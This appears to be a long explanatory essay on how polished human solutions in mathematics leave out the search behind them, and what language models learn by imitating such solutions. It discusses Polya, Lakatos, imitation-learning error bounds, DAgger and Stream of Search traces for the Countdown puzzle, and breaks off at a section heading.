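# Polished human solutions as training demonstrations: the search they conceal and what models learn from them

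## What a finished solution leaves out

An author writes a polished solution after solving the problem, keeping only the steps that worked and ordering them for the reader. Textbook proofs, model answers and most research papers in mathematics take this form. Language models learn much of their mathematics from such texts, which omit the work of finding the answer. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, compare the model to a person who has seen only correct solutions and might conclude that one has to solve problems "in one clean pass". Mathematicians complained about polished writing long before language models existed.

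### One puzzle written two ways

Countdown is a number puzzle that takes its name from a British television game. The player receives a few numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each once, to reach the target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 10 and the target is 38. A polished solution has three lines:

- 4 × 10 = 40
- 6 ÷ 3 = 2
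- 40 − 2 = 38

Anyone can verify this in a few seconds. How to find it is another matter. A search trace is a record of problem solving in the order it happened, including failed attempts and returns to earlier points, and for this puzzle it might run as follows:

1. Try 3 × 10 = 30. That leaves 4, 6 and 30.
2. 30 + 4 + 6 = 40, which is two too many.
3. 30 + 6 − 4 = 32. 30 + 4 − 6 = 28. 4 × 6 = 24, and 30 + 24 = 54. The remaining combinations of 4, 6 and 30 miss as well, so give up on 3 × 10.
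4. Go back to 3, 4, 6 and 10. Try 4 × 10 = 40. That leaves 3, 6 and 40.
5. 40 − 6 = 34. With the 3, this gives 37 or 31, or 102 by multiplication, or a fraction. Give up on 40 − 6.
6. Go back to 3, 6 and 40. The 40 is two too many, so look for a 2: 6 ÷ 3 = 2.
7. 40 − 2 = 38. Every number appears once and the target is right.

A dead end is a partial attempt from which the answer cannot be reached. Both 3 × 10 = 30 and 40 − 6 = 34 are dead ends here, although they come within two and one of the target. Backtracking means giving up on an approach and resuming from an earlier point. The solver returns to the start after 3 × 10 fails, but goes back only one step after 40 − 6 fails, keeping 4 × 10 = 40, which turns out to be useful.

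Even this small puzzle allows 1,152 sequences of operations. Gandhi and colleagues count four operations for each possible pair of numbers, so four numbers allow 24 opening moves, then 12, then 4. Of these sequences, 48 begin with 3 × 10. In one of their printed examples, where the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18, the polished solution takes three operations. A simple program's search trace for the same puzzle goes through 31 operations before reaching 18 by a different route.

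The three lines most obviously leave out the failed branches in the trace. A reader cannot tell from them that 3 × 10 is hopeless, so the next player may well try it again. In a 2026 essay, the control theorist Eduardo Sontag described the same waste in research. A failed proof often shows precisely where a chain of implications breaks, but journals don't usually have a place for it, so mathematicians repeat attempts that others have already abandoned.

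A finished solution also leaves out the reasons for turning back. In step 5 the solver abandons 40 − 6 because two numbers allow only a handful of results and none of them is 38. Even a search trace can give little of this reasoning. The traces that Gandhi and colleagues built spell out each position, each return to an earlier one and each check against the target. They leave implicit the program's estimate of how far each position is from the goal and its decisions to discard unpromising branches, so a learner can see that the program turned back but not why.

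A finished solution can also hide the order in which the solver found the steps. The polished version puts 6 ÷ 3 = 2 before 40 − 2 = 38, but in the trace the solver first wanted a 2 and only then worked out how to make one. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (2012) describes the same reversal in proofs, where people often search backward from the goal, setting up subgoals, and afterwards rewrite the result as a forward derivation because readers follow that more easily.

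The polished version also omits the final check that every number appears exactly once, and any sign that the solver had a choice. Another answer is 10 − 3 = 7, 6 × 7 = 42, 42 − 4 = 38. The three lines don't show why the solver multiplied 4 by 10 instead, or whether the solver noticed the alternative.

In research, the search is far longer relative to the finished solution. In *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow considered the idea of recording mathematicians at work, and wrote that he had sometimes spent weeks on a theorem and written up only the last day's work.

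### Why writers take the search out

The most obvious reason to leave out the search is its length. Gandhi and colleagues restricted their puzzles to four numbers partly because a search trace for five can run to 60,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The polished solution to a five-number puzzle needs only four operations, and few readers would want the longer document. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2011), in *Does Mathematics Look Certain in the Front, but Fallible in the Back?*, quote the mathematician Armand Borel, who said that authors organise papers "for maximal efficiency of the exposition", leave out all the false leads, and often reverse the order of discovery. Authors also cut sound steps. *Further examples of apodictic discourse, I* (2025) notes that mathematicians commonly accept a gap in a proof as long as the audience can easily fill it.

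Another reason for leaving out failed attempts is that they don't help a reader become certain that a theorem is true. For that, the reader needs each step to follow from earlier ones. In a passage by Campbell that Greiffenhagen and Sharrock reproduce, the educator's case for Euclid is that his format makes the key assumptions stand out and allows systematic verification. The mathematician Reuben Hersh writes in *Mathematics Has a Front and a Back* (1991) that preparing mathematics for the public also involves getting rid of loose ends. If experts disagree about whether somebody has proved a theorem, the textbook author leaves the theorem out.

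Mathematicians leave out some of the search just from habit. *The meaning of doing mathematics* (2025) calls it a habit that they don't write about explorations that proved irrelevant to the final argument, and warns that new questions may come from those explorations. The standard sequence of definition, theorem and proof leaves no place for them, whereas experimental scientists at least write a methods section.

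Authors may also be unable to supply the missing part. Fortnow doubted that recordings would be enough, because most breakthroughs happen inside people's heads and mathematicians can rarely explain how a clever idea came to them. Part of the search is never written down, so a fuller write-up could not restore it.

### The complaint

The best-known version is about Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose published proofs gave few hints of how he found them. The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel supposedly compared him to a fox that "effaces his tracks in the sand with his tail". The evidence for this quote is weak, because MacTutor's *Niels Abel*, a page in an online archive of the history of mathematics, takes it from a book by G. F. Simmons published in 1992, more than 160 years after Abel's death.

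In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*, George Polya (1954) distinguished "finished mathematics", which consists only of proofs, from "mathematics in the making", which resembles any other human knowledge in the making. A mathematician has to guess a theorem before proving it, and has to guess the idea of the proof before carrying out the details. Polya called this guessing plausible reasoning and thought students should learn it alongside proof. He knew no foolproof way to teach it, but he wrote that it was a practical skill, which people acquire by imitation and practice, so he offered examples to imitate. He wanted students to imitate the motives behind a discovery and the plausible inferences that led to it, which a polished solution leaves out. He acknowledged that his examples were likely stories of how a discovery could have happened rather than records of actual searches, since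 nobody really knows how a discovery happened.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had translated Polya's earlier book *How to Solve It* into Hungarian, was angrier. In *The Deductivist versus the Heuristic Approach* (1976), an appendix to his *Proofs and Refutations*, he described a "deductivist style" that starts with artificial-looking definitions, then states theorems with so many conditions that nobody could have guessed them, and ends with the proof. He said the student has to watch this "conjuring act" without asking how the trick works, and he complained that the style "hides the struggle, hides the adventure."

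His main example shows what he thought students were missing. Euler conjectured that for any polyhedron the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals two. Cauchy offered a proof that begins by removing one face and flattening the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a counterexample, a solid cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, for which the sum is four. Rechecking the proof reveals a hidden assumption, that the surface can be flattened once a face is removed, and this leads to a new conjecture restricted to convex polyhedra. If an author prints only the final version, readers can't see why the theorem includes the word "convex".

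Hersh borrowed the terms "front" and "back" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who distinguished the front of a restaurant, where the customers sit, from the kitchen at the back. Mathematics in front is formal and precise, while in the back, among colleagues, it is fragmentary and people say "maybe" and "it looks like". Hersh wrote that the standard style of exposition purges mathematics of "the personal, the controversial, and the tentative". He was mostly concerned with the public image of mathematics, and thought the subject seemed certain largely because the public didn't see the back.

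Campbell's warning bears more directly on learning by imitation. He feared that students would mistake "the polished jewels" for the reasoning itself, when they are its end product. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock write that students may then try to reason that way when they do mathematics themselves, which is impossible. The philosopher of education Paul Ernest, whom they also quote, wrote that reversing the order of invention creates obstacles to learning. These are all judgements of experienced teachers and scholars, but Polya wanted researchers to investigate his own views on invention and teaching with the methods of experimental psychology.

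### The defence

A proof is meant to establish a result and let other people use it, and the history of how it was found mostly gets in the way of both. Hersh saw nothing sinister in the separation of front and back and called it "a practical necessity". The topologist William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding, a broader aim than producing theorems. That aim is a reason to explain where an idea came from, but equally a reason to spare readers the author's wrong turns.

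Sontag admired a colleague at Rutgers who taught proofs by first showing the natural approaches that fail, and he tried the same with undergraduates. Their evaluations complained that "the professor makes lots of mistakes". He still thinks failed attempts are worth preserving in a form that machines can search, but he would be unhappy to lose the traditional paper, because an archive of millions of correct statements and failed proofs would be almost useless to a person without some guide to its ideas.

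Greiffenhagen and Sharrock dispute the charge that polished mathematics misleads. They point out that the process of making something naturally differs from the finished product, as it does with films and novels. They studied video recordings of graduate logic lectures and of meetings between a supervisor and doctoral students. They argue that finished mathematics is a later stage of the unfinished work, with the same forms of reasoning and standards of certainty. This is a fair answer to Hersh on the public image of mathematics. It is a weaker answer to Polya, because a finished proof can meet the same standards as the work that led to it and still leave out the guessing that a student needs to learn.

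The critics' alternative, a tidy dialogue of conjectures and counterexamples like Lakatos's, is also written afterwards. It may teach better than a bare proof, but it is not a search trace. In *Philosophy Enters the Mathematics Classroom* (1981), Paul Wolfson objected that Lakatos said little about the mathematical reasons for the rise of the axiomatic method, and he collected complaints from historians that Lakatos had got the history wrong.

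Perhaps the best argument for the polished solution comes from Polya's own book. He tells readers that some of his printed solutions are very short because they assume the reader has already made an earnest attempt. Someone who has tried and failed can look at the solution, pick out the key idea, close the book and work out the rest. On this account, a polished solution is good teaching material for a learner who has already searched for a solution themselves.

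### How language models learn from solutions

Whether a language model brings anything of the kind depends on its training. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, surveyed the datasets used to train and test models on mathematics and found that these mostly present solutions in streamlined textbook style, with little about the intermediate stages. They accept that such data suits a system whose only task is to search for proofs, but object that mathematicians do much more than that.

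Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each token that might come next. Training by next-token prediction adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that actually come next in real text become more probable. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, training increases the sum over t of log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}). Training on the Countdown solution above makes the model more likely to write "38" after "40 − 2 =". It also makes the model more likely to write "4 × 10" directly after the puzzle, although nothing in the preceding text explains that choice.

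Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large and varied collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on chosen example texts, such as problems paired with worked solutions. Each example is a demonstration, an instance of a task being done that is given to a learner to learn from. Researchers in robotics and other fields use the term imitation learning for training a system to reproduce the behaviour in demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the system learns to predict the demonstrator's next step from the situation so far. SFT is behavioural cloning applied to text, where the situation is the text so far and the step is the next token.

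A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model produces one token at a time and can read what it has already written, so the written steps work as scratch paper. A chain of thought need not contain any search, so the three clean lines of the Countdown solution would qualify, as would the seven-step trace with its wrong turns. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought that explore, check and revise. In practice, these look much more like the seven-step trace.

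Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires problems whose answers a program can check, but no worked solutions. Countdown is ideal because a program can confirm that an expression uses each number once and equals 38. The model attempts a problem several times, the program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0, and training makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. In a common version, the size of the adjustment depends on the difference between an attempt's reward and the average for that problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. When the reward depends only on the answer, an attempt that reaches 38 after two dead ends gets the same reward as one that reaches it directly. Developers can change this; in one experiment, Gandhi and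 colleagues used a reward that depended on both correctness and length.

The same team also tried STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method between imitation and reinforcement learning. The model generates attempts, a program discards those that get the wrong answer, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest and repeat. The training step is ordinary SFT, but the demonstrations are the model's own successful attempts.

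To compare models trained in these different ways, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, that is 10% for one attempt and about 65% for ten. Researchers do not know p, so they sample n attempts, where n is larger than k, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average the estimates over a set of problems. The choice of k matters because a training method that makes a model reliable on problems it used to solve one time in ten will raise pass@1 sharply but may leave pass@100 almost unchanged.

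## Why clean solutions mislead a learner that imitates them

People who expect training on polished solutions to cause problems give three reasons. First, the text omits the thinking behind its first line, so the model has to write that line without having done the thinking. Second, the text never shows what follows a mistake, so the model gets no practice at recovering. Third, the text portrays an author who never goes wrong and never needs to check. These reasons are separate, since an author could explain where every idea came from and still include no mistakes, or could correct a dozen arithmetic mistakes without explaining where the main idea came from.

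### The thinking before the first line

In January 2025 language models did well on school algebra and badly on olympiad problems. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, proposed an explanation. For a simple problem, the textbook solution really does describe how people get the answer: they factorise, cancel, and write down each step as they take it. For a hard problem, the author writes the solution after a long process that the text omits. Xiang and colleagues picture it like this:

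q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

Here q is the question, z₁ to z_K are hidden thoughts, s₁ to s_n are the written steps, and a is the answer. The thoughts come one after another, followed by the written solution as a whole. The sequence of hidden thoughts is called a Meta Chain-of-Thought.

They express the difference in two formulas. The usual account of a chain of thought is

p(a | q) ∝ ∫ p(a | s₁, …, s_n, q) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, q) dS

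In words, take every chain of written steps that might lead to the answer, multiply the probability of the chain by the probability of the answer given that chain, and add up the results. The probability of a chain is a product with one factor for each step, given the question and the steps before it. A model that writes from left to right can manage this as long as each single step is easy to predict. For hard problems, they propose instead

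p(a, s₁, …, s_n | q) ∝ ∫ p(a, s₁, …, s_n | z₁, …, z_K, q) · ∏ₜ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, q) dZ

The step-by-step product now runs over the hidden thoughts, and the written steps and the answer appear together in one factor that depends on all the thoughts. A model that has only the question and the written steps must predict s₁ from q alone, and there is no limit to how much computation that might take.

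The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a model has to answer without writing any steps. Xiang and colleagues asked models for the value of (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, but GPT-4o and Claude never got it right when they had to answer immediately. They got it right when they wrote out the algebra. On this view, a model also needs to work out a polished solution to a hard problem before writing it.

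Their main example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A finite set of points lies in the plane, with no three on a line. A line through one of them, the pivot, rotates clockwise until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this process continues forever. The task is to show that some starting point and line make every point a pivot infinitely often.

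The solution is short. Suppose the number of points is odd, and start with a line through one point that leaves equally many of the others on each side. When the pivot passes from P to Q, P ends up on the side that Q has just left, so the two sides stay equal. Any other point also has a line through it that splits the set equally, and within half a turn the moving line becomes parallel to that line. Two different parallel lines cannot both split the set equally, so the two lines coincide, and the windmill has reached the chosen point. The same happens on every later half-turn.

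The first step is to choose a line with equally many points on either side, but the question doesn't mention counting points. The choice is useful only because the counts stay fixed and because just one line in each direction can split the set equally. A reader learns both facts only after the line is chosen. The version Xiang and colleagues print doesn't even state that the counts stay fixed. They write that most contestants tried arguments about the convex hull (the outline around the outermost points) or about graphs, without success, and that the successful ones experimented with the geometry. The solution is easy to find online, but hardly any discussion of why the convex hull fails is available.

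Training on this text helps a model answer the windmill question again. To solve a new problem, the model needs whatever would have suggested such a line, and the text doesn't contain it.

As evidence, Xiang and colleagues point to the length of models' answers on a set of competition problems graded by difficulty. Most models wrote solutions about as long as the human ones at every level. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did so only on the easiest problems. On harder ones it wrote far more, and its lead in accuracy grew. This fits the theory, but o1 may have differed from the other models in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that the hidden thoughts explain its lead. Xiang and colleagues also accept that a model can do some of the hidden thinking in its internal computation before it writes anything, and that larger models can do more of it, so how much a polished solution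 hides depends on the model learning from it.

Many first steps are less mysterious than the windmill's. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, use the problem of proving that no coprime positive integers satisfy a² + b² = 6c². A textbook would divide by 3 and compare remainders. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1, and 3 can't divide both a and b because they are coprime, so the left side leaves 1 or 2 while the right side leaves 0. In their imagined search, the solver first compares the sizes of the numbers and gets stuck, then tries remainders on division by 2, which fails because a and b could both be odd, and then tries 3. An expert would think of 2 and 3 straight away, since they are the primes that divide 6, but can't tell in advance which one will work. The solver therefore needs a reasonable chance of picking the right step and the ability to backtrack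 from a wrong one.

### What follows a mistake

From every point in a polished solution, the author went on to reach the answer. During fine-tuning, a model continues the author's correct text, but in use it continues its own, which may contain mistakes. This difference between training and use is called a distribution mismatch.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this mismatch can cost. Suppose a task has T steps, and a bad step costs 1. The learner has imitated an expert well, so in the situations that the expert reaches, it makes a mistake with probability ε. Until its first mistake the learner has been in only such situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. After that its training guarantees nothing, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t then costs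 T − t + 1. Adding up over all the steps gives

εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell's bound on the extra cost of imitation is εT², where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. With an error rate of 2% and a task of 50 steps, a learner that never recovers from its first mistake gets about 19 steps wrong on average, while one that recovers immediately gets one wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite problems where the cost does grow quadratically.

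They also show that the extra cost can grow in proportion to T instead if the learner is trained on situations it reaches itself, until its error rate is ε there too. A run in which the learner acts for t steps before the expert takes over can differ from one in which it acts for t + 1 steps only if the learner makes a mistake at the extra step, which happens with probability ε on average. If one such mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert handles the rest, then the T changes that lead from a run by the expert alone to a run by the learner alone add at most uTε. When the expert can get back on track in a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. But if one mistake can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

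Whether a writer can recover from a mistake in a solution depends on what they are allowed to write. In the earlier Countdown puzzle, if a model must answer in three clean lines, it has already failed once it starts with 3 × 10. If it may write "go back to 3, 4, 6 and 10", the mistake adds only a few lines, but polished solutions give it no practice at writing this.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

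1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner performs the task, and the experimenters record every situation that it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. The expert states what to do in each of these situations.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

In DAgger's early rounds, the expert can take some of the steps, because a poor learner gets into situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train one program to steer in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and another to play Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. In Countdown, the expert would look at the model's failed attempts to continue from 3 × 10 and write "give up on 3 × 10". DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions about the learner's own mistakes, which a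 collection of textbooks can't do.

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove in a toy model that fine-tuning on clean solutions does not train backtracking. The model has to find a target in a maze, where several corridors lead away from a fork and the target is at the end of one of them. Each corridor is divided into sections, and several parallel paths connect the two ends of each section. The model first learns the map, and at every junction it takes each available path with equal probability. Wei and Kim then fine-tune it on shortest routes to the target. It learns to keep going forward almost every time, but its probabilities on the way back from a dead end stay exactly as they were, because the shortest routes contain no backward moves.

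This makes the model very slow. After retreating through a section, it keeps retreating with probability 1/(L + 1). Otherwise it turns around and, having learned to go forward, goes all the way back to the dead end. The expected time to find the target grows as W·L^K, while a model that has learned to retreat needs time proportional to W·K. With 15 corridors, 15 sections and 5 parallel paths, the model that retreats takes about 900 steps, whereas L^K alone is about 30 billion.

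Wei and Kim also prove that the same fine-tuning method works well if the training routes include retreats, so the problem is the demonstrations, not imitation itself. But the toy model chooses each move from the previous one alone. A language model can read everything it has written, and its pretraining data may include people correcting themselves, so its slowdown could be much smaller.

A model that imitates clean solutions can score well in training and still fail in use. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct a task whose first step is extremely hard to learn, while each later step is an easy update of the one before. Training always supplies the correct first step, so the model learns the later steps almost perfectly. In use, it has to guess the first step. It guesses correctly half the time, and otherwise carries the error through to the final answer.

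### How quickly errors add up

A popular version of this argument is based on multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.98, it gets them all right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If it also notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.4% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the success rate rises to 0.996⁵⁰, or 82%, even though the model is no better at getting a step right the first time.

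The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. It also assumes that every step is equally risky and that any error left in place spoils the answer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject both independence and equal risk. Drawing on earlier studies, they estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. They replace (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate and n the number of tokens, with

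(1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where k is the number of critical tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for critical and ordinary tokens. If k stops growing as texts get longer, the success rate stops falling. With five critical steps at 10% risk each and almost no risk elsewhere, it is 59% for 50 steps or for 500.

Concentrating the risk in fewer steps doesn't help by itself. Five steps at 20% risk and fifty steps at 2% both produce one error on average, and the five steps all succeed slightly less often, 33% of the time compared with 36%. The benefit comes from k growing more slowly than the text, and the evidence for that is indirect. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities together on one task.

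Dependence between errors can also make things worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more mistakes when the text they are continuing contains their own earlier mistakes, which it calls self-conditioning. Prompting the models to check their work didn't fully remove the effect. Deleting older turns from the context helped considerably, but this works only when later steps don't depend on those turns. These results are close to what Ross and Bagnell feared, since the first mistake makes the next more likely. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) separates two ways errors can build up. The mean squared error grows quadratically with the number of steps if each step adds an error that is never corrected, and exponentially if the reasoning is unstable, so that each step magnifies earlier errors.

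Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question the quadratic bound itself. They study behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the one that language models use in next-token prediction. Suppose the learner could in principle reproduce the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Suppose also that the total reward for an attempt has a fixed maximum R, as when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner then falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most about

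R · log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of policies (ways of behaving) that the learner chooses among and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they found that longer tasks were no harder to imitate. Their results for language generation mostly agreed but were less clear-cut.

This is a good reply to the claim that imitation must fail on long tasks. It assumes that the learner can represent the expert, but not that the expert is any good. With polished solutions, the expert is an imaginary writer who goes directly from the windmill question to the line that splits the points equally. A model that could reproduce this writer would have no mistakes to recover from, but the argument about hidden thoughts is a reason to doubt that any model could.

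Length matters again when the learner can't represent the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that next-token prediction can then multiply the learner's unavoidable error by a factor proportional to the sequence length, and that efficient algorithms probably can't do much better in the worst case. It remained open whether querying the expert, as in DAgger, could avoid this. Gandhi and colleagues also connect snowballing errors with poor foresight, attributing both to a limited ability to search and backtrack.

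### An author who never errs

People who copy a demonstrator usually make the near-optimality assumption, that the demonstrator's recorded behaviour is close to the best available for the goal. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often use a softer version, the noisily rational model:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β · R(trajectory))

A trajectory is a complete sequence of steps, R is its reward, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator prefers better trajectories. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows, probability concentrates on the best ones. The model allows for mistakes, which seems right for human problem solvers, but it is inaccurate when the records of their work have been edited.

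Suppose a puzzle has eight lines of attack, of which one works, and the solver has no useful hints and picks one at random. Give the line that works a reward of 1 and the others 0. Under the model, the solver picks the right line with probability e^β/(e^β + 7). For the real solver this is 1/8, so β = 0. But authors publish only what worked, so every record in the archive shows the right line at the first attempt. The probability of N such records is

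[e^β / (e^β + 7)]^N

and it keeps rising as β rises. At β = 2 the model gives each record a probability of 51%, at β = 5 it gives 95%, and at β = 10 more than 99.9%. The best fit is an infinite β, which describes a solver who never errs.

The fit also misjudges how much the solver values checking. We can add a term w·c to the reward, where c is the number of checks and returns in a trajectory and w is the value the solver places on each one. Maximum likelihood adjusts w to make the predicted average of c match the average in the records, which is zero because the authors removed the checks and returns. The fit therefore keeps lowering w, and the predicted solver approaches one who never checks. This is consistent with the infinite β, because a solver who always chooses correctly would gain nothing from checking.

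Finished solutions may be near-optimal as answers, since they are correct, short and easy to follow. However, their steps do not show how the solver found them, and a solver who knew only the question had no reason to write those steps straight down. Finished solutions may still be good evidence of what the solver was trying to achieve, and some methods for inferring rewards use this evidence.

Restoring the search doesn't completely fix the noisily rational model, because the model assumes that the demonstrator knows the reward of every trajectory and only sometimes slips. Under that assumption, a careful solver who explores seven dead ends because there was no way to tell in advance which approach would work looks careless. To interpret a search trace properly, a learner also has to consider what the solver knew at each point.

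### Three forks

A small tree shows what a model loses when it copies only the successful path. The eight lines of attack can be arranged as a tree with three successive choices between left and right, leading to eight ends, or leaves, one of which is good. Nothing at a fork indicates which way leads to the good leaf, but a checker can recognise that leaf. In clean records from many such puzzles, the path goes left about half the time at every fork. A model that imitates these records learns to guess at each fork and to stop at the first leaf it reaches, because no record turns back. One attempt succeeds with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 time in 8.

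A solver that backtracks through the whole tree always succeeds. A wrong turn makes it visit four extra leaves at the first fork, two at the second, and one at the third. Each wrong turn has a probability of one half, so the solver visits 1 + 2 + 1 + ½ = 4.5 leaves on average, including the good leaf.

A model that never backtracks can still try again from the start. The probability that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds, which is pass@8 for the tree, is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or 66%. It is below 100% because some attempts repeat earlier failures, so eight attempts reach only about five different leaves on average.

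| Method | Leaves visited | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no return moves | 1 | 12.5% |
| Independent attempts with a checker | up to 8 | 66% |
| Independent attempts with a checker | up to 18 | 91% |
| Independent attempts with a checker | up to 35 | 99% |
| Exhaustive backtracking | 4.5 on average, at most 8 | 100% |

Repeated sampling can partly replace backtracking, so a developer who can easily check answers may not mind that clean solutions don't teach a model to recover from mistakes. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on a large set of worked mathematics solutions. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from about 20% to 40% when it gave one answer per problem, but at least one of 64 attempts was correct on nearly 85% of the problems. They accept that in theory tree search is more efficient than parallel sampling but doesn't add a fundamentally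 new capability.

But repeated sampling needs the checker. Without one, people commonly take the most frequent answer, which works when correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ from one another. In the three-fork tree, all eight leaves are equally likely, so voting does no better than a single guess. Xiang and colleagues warn that for some problems, checking a solution may be as hard as finding one.

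Backtracking also works less well on longer problems than the tree suggests. With 20 forks there are 1,048,576 leaves. Independent attempts need about a million tries on average, and exhaustive backtracking still visits about half a million leaves, which is too many for most purposes. But a solver that can recognise a wrong turn as soon as it has taken it makes one move at a fork half the time and two the other half, for an average of 30 forward moves over all 20 forks.

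Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove a general version of this. They consider a model that keeps its failed attempts in view, marks the step where each one went wrong, and becomes less likely to take that step again. Ruling out a bad early step eliminates every attempt that would continue from it, not just the one that failed. If the model can identify the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, even where independent sampling would need exponentially many. If it can find only mistakes in the second half of its attempts, its chance of getting the first step right may not improve at all until it has failed about 2^(n/2) times, where n is the number of steps. A demonstration that teaches a model to turn back therefore saves few attempts unless it also teaches the model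 how far back to go. In experiments that compare backtracking with repeated sampling, the value of backtracking varies with the task.

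## Search records compared with clean solutions in puzzles and logic

The most direct test of these arguments is to train one model on search traces and another on polished solutions to the same problems. Puzzles and simple logic problems suit this test because a program can solve them by trial and error and print every step. Researchers can generate as many search traces as they need without recording human reasoning, then delete the failed branches to make the matching polished solutions.

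Gandhi and colleagues describe two earlier or concurrent projects that trained models on such records of searches. In procedure cloning, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to mimic search methods step by step. For Searchformer, Lehnert and colleagues (2024) used traces of A*, a standard planning algorithm that ranks each position by the distance travelled to reach it plus an estimate of the distance remaining. Both teams had their model copy a search with one fixed way of scoring positions, and Lehnert's team also tried to make the search more efficient. Gandhi's team wanted a model that could switch between search methods and perhaps find new ones.

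### A search written as text

A search through a puzzle has the shape of a tree, while a language model reads and writes a single line of tokens. Stream of Search, the format that Gandhi's team invented, flattens the tree by listing positions in the order in which the program visits them and giving each one an address. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes a small Countdown example, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The trace runs as follows:

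1. State the target, the numbers available and the operations so far (none).
2. Try 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. Label this position 0,0 and move to it.
3. 3 + 10 = 13 misses the target. Move to 0,0 again. 10 − 3 = 7 misses too.
4. Go back to the start and try 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 and 1, so both miss.
5. Go back to the start and try 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. 5 + 5 = 10, and the goal is reached.

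The first move produces the target number but leaves the 3 unused, so it is a dead end. Each level of the tree adds one number to the address, so 0,0,1 is the second position below 0,0. To backtrack, the program writes that it is moving to an earlier address and restates the position there. A model trained on these texts can do the same without an outside program tracking its position.

Gandhi and colleagues produced their traces with 12 search strategies. Some were depth-first, following one branch to its end before trying the next. The others were breadth-first, listing the possible next positions, keeping the one to five most promising, and then moving down a level. The programs judged promise by one of two rough rules: how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target, or how far that sum was from the nearest factor of the target.

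These rules often mislead the search. In the earlier puzzle with 3, 4, 6 and 10 and a target of 38, the opening 4 × 10 = 40 leaves numbers that add up to 49, which is 11 away from the target. The openings 4 × 6, 3 × 10, 3 × 6 and 3 × 4 all score better, but all four are dead ends. A breadth-first search that uses the sum rule and keeps four positions therefore discards every route to the answer at its first step. Across 500,000 four-number puzzles, the searches found a solution only 57% of the time.

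### Countdown taught both ways

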